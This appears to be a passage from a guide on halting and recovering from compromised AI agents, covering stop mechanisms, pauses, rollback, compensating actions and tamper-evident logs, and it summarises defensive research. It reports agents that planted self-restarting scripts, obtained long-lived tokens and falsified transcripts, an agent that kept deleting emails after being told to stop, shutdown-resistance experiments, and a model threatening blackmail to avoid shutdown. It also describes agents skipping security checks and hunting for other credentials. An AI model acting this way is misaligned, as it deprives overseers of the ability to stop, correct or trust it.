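The July attack left behind most of these leftovers. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a script that collected new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Ending an agent's process at OpenAI would not have stopped that script, and noze describes a set of self-restarting programs across 11 of the servers. The agents had also used a stolen key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, so a network cut had to cover that route too. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not stop them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

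Revoking a token does not always end access immediately either, since some services accept it until it expires. On 9 July, agents got OpenAI's package service to issue them tokens that lasted a year.

New runs can start after the old ones have ended. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking evaluation from launching and removed it from its list of evaluations, which prevented anything from restarting it. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. They then found another version of the model still in light use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each one by hand.

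For the invoice assistant, a sensible order would be:

1. Press the stop button in the harness, which should hold every new tool call, including those from sub-agents.
2. Cut the assistant's network access, to catch any program running outside the harness. The bookkeeper needs a separate connection for the next steps.
3. Revoke the three tokens, starting with the bank's, and any tokens the assistant passed on.
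4. Disable scheduled runs and cancel payments and emails that are still waiting.
5. Save the transcript and a list of running programs, then end the assistant's processes.

The interrupt comes first because it is quick and loses nothing if the alarm is false. Revoking a token while the agent is still running causes an error, and the agent may treat that error as an obstacle and search for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. Ending the process too early can destroy the only record of what the model was working from.

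If the firm suspects that someone has copied a token, the bookkeeper should revoke the bank token first, because a thief can use it without the harness. If any step fails, the bookkeeper should go straight to the next one and investigate the failure later.

### An agent that kept deleting after its owner said stop

Sending a stop message is the easiest of the five methods and the least reliable. The harness adds "stop" to the model's context, but the model can't respond until its next step, and it may follow other text in the context instead. If injected text has taken over the agent, that text may also include an instruction to ignore stop messages.

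Summer Yue's experience with OpenClaw in February 2026 is the best-known example. The agent may have started deleting emails because a summary had dropped her instruction to wait for approval, and she then had trouble stopping it. In a post on 23 February, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, she wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. A screenshot shows her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on that computer.

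Her first-hand posts establish that messages failed to stop the agent and that ending the processes worked. They leave the size of the loss less certain. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) puts it at more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The posts also don't show whether the model received her messages and carried on or the harness held them back until the model had finished.

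The difference hardly mattered to her. She needed a stop button on her phone that acted on the harness, and she didn't have one. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but the firm with an invoice assistant shouldn't count such a promise as a safeguard.

### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would allow a shutdown that interrupted their work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design. Thirteen models each worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the researchers told the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

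The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

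The models may have resisted shutdown because the original instructions were ambiguous. The researchers had asked them to finish a set of problems without saying that the shutdown mattered more than the task. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reran the experiment with three leading models and told them that complying meant continuing to request problems. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that, so the reruns are good evidence that confusion about the task caused much of the behaviour.

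Thorstad adds that this was a single study of one harmless task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He concludes that it gives little support to fears that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe. A firm has the more modest concern of whether its agent will stop when told to, and the bookkeeper's instructions will often be ambiguous. Somebody who types "hold on, is this right?" halfway through a payment run gives a less clear order than Palisade did. If the agent misunderstands and carries on, it does the same damage as if it had carried on deliberately.

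All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, but the test's design is still relevant. The model was able to get around the shutdown script because the script was part of the environment it was working in. A stop button in the harness, on a machine that the agent's tools can't reach, would have ended the run however the model interpreted its instructions.

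The models also had advance notice of the shutdown, as did Claude 4 in an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes. Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to switch it off at 5 pm and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The setting was contrived, but keeping plans for stopping an agent out of the mailbox it reads is an easy precaution for a firm to take.

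### Pausing when nobody answers

A stop button is no use while the bookkeeper is asleep. The firm can run the assistant only during working hours, pay someone to be on call, or have the harness pause the assistant automatically when an alert goes unanswered. OpenAI is developing this kind of automatic pause for its evaluations. The pause puts an upper limit on the part of the estimate that covers how long people take to notice and decide.

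Any employee should be able to pause the assistant, so that a junior who sees something odd doesn't have to find a manager first. Outsiders may notice a problem before anyone inside the firm does, as Hugging Face did, so the firm should also give its bank and suppliers the number of someone who can pause the assistant. A monitor can safely be allowed to pause it too, but only a person who has established what happened should be able to restart it.

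False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reports for auto mode's classifier. Agents taking 163 actions an hour would then trigger a false alarm about every hour and a half of work. If each alarm paused the work for 30 minutes, the agents would be idle about a quarter of the time.

Whether that is worth paying depends on what a pause prevents. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm a pause would avert and *C* the cost of pausing for nothing, then a pause is worthwhile when

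*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a needless pause costs the firm £20 in staff time and a fraudulent payment costs £4,500, pausing makes sense even if only one alarm in 226 is real. A firm whose agent answers customers around the clock would have a much higher cost per needless pause, *C*, and might pause only the tools that move money or send data and leave the others running.

The formula leaves out how repeated false alarms affect staff. People who have restarted the assistant 20 times without finding anything will probably restart it the next time without checking. An attacker can also exploit an automatic pause by sending the mailbox text that is certain to trigger the monitor. The firm would lose hours of work, though the attacker would gain nothing from the bank.

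Pausing an agent halfway through a task can itself do harm. If the assistant stops after creating a payment but before marking the invoice as paid in the ledger, the invoice will still be listed as unpaid on the next run, and the assistant may pay it again. A coding agent that stops while changing a database's structure could leave an application unable to read its own records.

The harness can avoid much of this by pausing between tool calls instead of during one, and by treating certain calls as a group. For the invoice assistant, one group would be creating a payment and updating the ledger. The harness would let the assistant finish the group before pausing it for an ordinary alert. If the alert was serious, such as a triggered tripwire, the harness would stop the assistant at once, even if that left the group unfinished, because the next call might be the attacker's. In both cases the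 harness should record the last step, so that whoever restarts the assistant can check the bank before the assistant pays anyone else.

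## Recovery: what can be undone after an agent has acted

Pausing the invoice assistant prevents further harm, but the false account number is still in the supplier list, the payment is still at the bank and the reply is still in somebody's inbox. The firm has to repair each separately.

### Why resetting the conversation isn't enough

Many agent products can rewind a session to a checkpoint, a saved state from which the agent can continue. The simplest versions only remove the later messages from the agent's context. If the agent changed a supplier list after the checkpoint, the change remains after the rewind, but the agent has no record of making it.

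An agent may also repeat actions that the rewind removed from its context. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, who also controls the service that confirms receipts. Bob's service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to just before the transfer. The agent then pays Bob again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

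In a test that ran Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank, all ten restored sessions paid twice, while none of the ten sessions without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect only once. They propose having a second model compare each new call with a log of earlier ones, but they had not yet built this. A simpler fix may be enough for the invoice assistant. If the harness derives the payment reference from the invoice number, a repeated payment will have the same reference and the bank can reject it.

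Rewinding can also bring back an approval that somebody has already used. For example, an employee could get a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, rewind the agent to the moment after the approval, and tell it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

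Text can keep affecting a model after it is removed, because model servers often store intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of seven open-weight model families in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

### Three classes of action

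An action is reversible if someone can restore the exact earlier state, compensable if a further action, such as a refund, can offset it, and irreversible if neither is possible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. Compensation requires a known further action that leads to an acceptable result at a limited and predictable cost.

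| What the assistant did | Reversible | Open to compensation | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the supplier list | The file store has the old version and nobody has used the new one | Staff have used the new version, but the firm can correct what followed | No copy of the old version remains |
| Created a payment | The payment is still in the bank's queue | A genuine supplier received the money and will refund it | A thief has withdrawn the money |
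| Emailed a confidential document | The harness is still holding the message | Rarely, because a deletion request can't offset the disclosure | The recipient has the message |

The same tool call can belong to different recovery classes. A regular supplier who receives a payment twice can credit the next invoice, but if a thief receives the money, recovery depends on banks and perhaps the police. Waghmare and Sufi class actions as "hard to recover" if recovery needs a person or an outside process. They class deliberately sending information to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipient may already have read it.

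A firm can make more actions reversible by preparing for them. It can turn on version history for the accounts folder, ask the bank to delay payments to new accounts, and hold outgoing mail for ten minutes. These delays help only if somebody checks the held payments and mail before they go out. Backups also need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backup along with the original.

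Recovery can also depend on small technical differences, such as the browser or the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a plain web form, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor.

Tool labels rarely help a firm sort actions in this way. MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as destructive but can't be used to specify how to undo its effects. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight ways a tool's effects on outside systems can go wrong, and finds that the standard labels don't fully express any of the guarantees needed to prevent them.

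Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe. The labels are not reliable enough to use as a reference, but a firm could use them as a starting point for its own list.

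Sorting actions by class may not reduce the number of approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded harmless runs and found that the rules would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a rule requiring approval before every change.

### Undoing one change without losing others

Suppose the assistant enters the false account number on Tuesday morning, and a colleague adds two genuine suppliers that afternoon. Restoring Monday's file removes the false number but also deletes the colleague's work.

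Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small text files. Restoring the whole file to undo the agent's edit also erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

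In a similar database test, undoing an agent's creation of a table also erased a row that somebody had later added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a check against the earlier state. A firm should therefore check that a recovery has removed the agent's mistake and kept legitimate later work. The tests used artificial files with one edit at a time and didn't cover recovery while other people were still working.

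### GoEX and checking after the action

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the result. It argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that will produce it. Its software includes an undo function to support this approach.

GoEX can undo a change in two ways. In reversal, a model writes a second command to undo each command, such as one that deletes a record the agent has just added. The model can get this wrong, so for databases and files GoEX first tests the pair of commands in an isolated environment. In versioning, GoEX saves the earlier state or keeps a database transaction open until the user accepts the change. Versioning is more reliable, but other users may have to wait for an open transaction to finish.

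Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting the agent's access, for instance by letting it read mail but not send it. Patil and colleagues presented GoEX as a design and did not measure how often its undo function worked.

Later evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands they review supports the doubts about checking an agent's actions beforehand. But checking afterwards works only if a person recognises the problem while the action can still be undone.

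### Checkpoints that include the files

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores an agent's files and conversation together. At each decision *t*, it records a checkpoint

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

where *c* is the context and *s* is the state of the agent's working folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint *k* and writes a note on what it learned from the failed attempt. The software restores the folder to s_k and the context to c_k, adds the notes from all failed attempts, and lets the agent continue.

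The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, using an agent that ran GPT-5.4. After each submission, a program showed the agent the first requirement it had failed to meet, and a run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement. The researchers also removed each part of the system in turn.

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent carried on | 62.2% |
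| Conversation only, with notes | 43.9% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Both, without notes | 51.2% |
| Both, with notes | 87.8% |

Restoring only the conversation gave a worse result than restoring nothing, probably because the agent then worked from an outdated description of its files.

In a separate test, the researchers took 50 failed runs and retried each from the same point. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that had to carry on. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) reports that a similar system, ReTRAIL, also improved success on four other benchmarks.

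AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a network request or a payment. Its tests involved accidental mistakes and a program that reported failures, but a successful fraud may produce no error. After a prompt injection, the same model that followed the hostile text would choose the checkpoint and write the notes, so it could carry the attack into the restored session. A firm recovering from an attack should have a person or separate software choose the checkpoint.

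### Holding changes until the task is finished

Another method delays an agent's changes until software has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the system checks how each result led to the next action, then either applies everything or discards it. For the invoice assistant, a check at this point could connect the waiting payment to the account number in the email.

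The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. An ordinary agent carried out the action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around harm that emerges over several steps, which favours a system that checks the whole sequence. When people had to approve every flagged task, the average task took about 23% longer.

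Cordon's rollback was also more complete than Git's. In 15 trials, Cordon left no unwanted differences, and every resumed task passed its check. An ordinary Git reset left a median of 73 differences because it doesn't remove new files that Git isn't tracking.

Staging works only for tools that Cordon controls, and Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it. Staging also doesn't suit a task that depends on the result of an outside action. If the assistant needs a supplier's answer to finish a task, its question can't wait in the outbox until the task is done.

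### Chains of compensating actions

Some jobs have to take effect one step at a time. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed a method for database jobs that run too long to hold everything back until the end. They divide a job into smaller transactions and give each a compensating transaction. With steps T₁ to Tₙ and compensations C₁, C₂ and so on, the system guarantees one of two sequences:

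T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, T_j, C_j, …, C₁

If the job fails partway through, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the invoice assistant creates a payment, marks the invoice as paid and then fails to file the receipt. The harness would mark the invoice as unpaid and then cancel the payment. Other people can see the intermediate results before the system reverses them, so a colleague might already have told the supplier that the money was coming.

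An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer can't write the whole sequence in advance. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) solve this with software that logs each tool call as pending before executing it, then marks it as completed or failed. If the harness crashes in between, the pending entry identifies an action that may have taken effect. After an error, RAC retries the call, looks for an alternative and, if both fail, compensates for the earlier actions in reverse order.

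In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no unwanted bookings in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent failed in all three runs. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to say how reliable the method is, but they show that a log doesn't guarantee a clean recovery.

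When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, would not cause errors. But a sent email has no compensating action either, so RAC would skip the most serious disclosures. The firm should itself list the tools whose lasting effects can't be undone, and have the harness report every use of them to a person.

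### Finding where the agent went wrong

All these methods need somebody or something to identify the first bad step. El Hamraoui and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 3.3 2B, to search for it by working backwards:

1. Another detector supplies a step where the agent may have left its task.
2. The small model judges whether that step served the task.
3. If it did not, the model lists the changes made in that step and consults the tools' documentation to sort them into reversible and irreversible.
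4. The model repeats this for the step before, and stops when several steps in a row look correct.
5. If the bad steps only read data, the system restores the conversation to the point before them. If any of them changed something, it sends a report to a person.

The researchers tested the system on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. An agent running GPT-4o normally achieved 35.3% of the tasks' goals, and none after they inserted a hostile instruction. With recovery, it achieved 27.5%. In a second test, the hostile text stayed where the agent would read it again, so the system added a warning to the restored conversation. The agent then achieved 35.0% of the goals, compared with 42.5% when there was no attack.

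Both tests covered only cases where the agent had read data without changing anything. Invoice fraud always involves a change, so the system would pass every such case to the bookkeeper, though the sorted list of changes could still save time. The search also depends on the first detector, which may be the weakest part. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems on which the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

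### Keeping safeguards in force during recovery

After a failure, an agent may skip a security check to complete its task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner stops working, the agent may upload the report unscanned.

The 756 trials covered seven models on file, upload and database tasks. Agents acted without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the protective service was deliberately made to fail, and in 9 of 247 runs when the fault was in a randomly chosen service. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so checking only the result would not have revealed the missing protection. Agents also lost a required protection in 84 of 251 runs without any fault.

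The proposed remedy, ARGUS, keeps the security requirements separate from the agent's plan. It records which conditions each action must meet and ties the evidence for them to a particular file or payment, so a scan of an old version doesn't count for a new one. It can test an alternative plan on copies, and it checks the conditions again just before each real action.

In a second experiment with 864 runs, agents acted without a required protection 97 times, all with ARGUS turned off. This is expected if its checks cover every relevant tool, so the effect on completed work is more informative. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also explained how to meet the missing conditions.

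Ma and colleagues then added payments and tested what happens when permission changes during recovery. Raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the limit. Across payments and the other three kinds of work, they scripted 112 actions that relied on outdated permission. ARGUS blocked all of them when it checked the current permission each time, but none when it relied on permission from the start of the session. The tests used fixed scripts instead of a model, and ARGUS doesn't protect against actions that bypass its checks.

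### The order of work after a compromise

After an attack on the invoice assistant, the firm could work in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Pause all tool calls, then copy the transcript, memory, configuration files and service logs before ending or restoring anything. If a thief may have the bank token, revoke it first.
2. Stop everything that could still act, including scheduled runs, sub-agents and queued payments.
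3. Revoke and replace every credential the assistant held or could have read. Include the keys that create credentials, because agents at OpenAI regained administrator access through a stolen one.
4. Find every change since the hostile text arrived, not just since the first bad payment.
5. Clean the assistant's memory and shared files, checking each place where hostile instructions can persist.
6. Rebuild the assistant from a clean installation and settings that a person has approved.
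7. Test it on copies of the firm's data with a simulated bank. Send it the original email to check that the safeguards hold, then a normal invoice to check that it still works.
8. Restore access in stages, starting with reading mail, then drafting replies, editing files and finally preparing payments.

This order stops the attack from undoing the repair. If the firm corrects the supplier list while a thief still has a working token, the thief can change it back. If the firm restarts the assistant before cleaning the shared folder, the assistant may read the hostile instruction again.

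Finding every change usually takes the most investigation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The firm could then start from the false account number and list the payments and emails that depended on it.

### Records the agent cannot alter

Asking the assistant is the quickest way to find out what happened, but its answer is not sufficient evidence. The model may no longer have the relevant text in its context, and an injection may still be affecting what it writes. Even an honest answer is an explanation generated afterwards rather than a record of what caused the action. OpenAI's agents also falsified some of their transcripts in July.

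Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend that the harness write the records and keep them in a store the agent can't modify. Each record includes a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and from the previous record's hash:

h_i = H(record_i, h_{i−1})

If somebody changes or deletes an earlier record, the later hashes no longer match. The hashes can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded, and somebody who controls the whole store could recalculate every hash to hide a change. The firm can make that harder by regularly saving the latest hash outside the store.

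The records also have to contain what an investigator needs. In a study Shah and Kathrotia cite, existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without that information, the firm can't tell whether the bookkeeper approved a change to the supplier list before or after the assistant made it.

The bank, the mail provider and the file store also keep their own records. The invoice assistant's tokens should not let it edit or delete them.

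### What a person has to decide

Software can copy logs, revoke a known list of tokens, compare records, reverse edits that nobody has changed since, and run the tests before a restart. People have to make several decisions that depend on knowledge or responsibilities the software doesn't have.

One problem in recovery is deciding which earlier state to trust. Suppose a hostile email arrived on Tuesday and staff discovered the resulting fraud on Thursday. Monday's supplier list looks safe, but the same attacker may have sent an earlier email that nobody noticed, so the bookkeeper should phone suppliers to confirm the important accounts.

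The firm also has to decide how much legitimate work to lose. Restoring Monday's list removes every later false entry, along with two days of genuine changes. Reversing only the assistant's edits keeps the genuine changes but may leave a false entry in place. The firm might reasonably restore all the bank details from Monday's list, because one missed error there could be expensive, and keep later changes to phone numbers and addresses.

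The firm must tell the people affected. It needs to contact the bank at once if a payment might still be recoverable, and to tell suppliers if their bank details or prices have been exposed. The law may also require it to notify others. Software can draft these messages, but a person should check the facts and take responsibility for what the firm admits or promises.

A person should also decide when to restart, because passing the tests doesn't prove that the firm has found the cause. That person should be able to explain how the attack worked and what now prevents it. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July without that understanding. If the cause is still unclear, the firm can restore read-only access and process payments by hand.

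There seem to be no published figures on how often organisations rehearse recovery from an agent's actions. In research, *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works it examined included any way to roll back changes.

The firm can run a small rehearsal of recovery itself. It could restore an old supplier list to a separate folder, cancel a £1 test payment and revoke a spare token, recording how long each takes. It should do this during the hours when the assistant normally runs, since the bank may not answer the phone at night.
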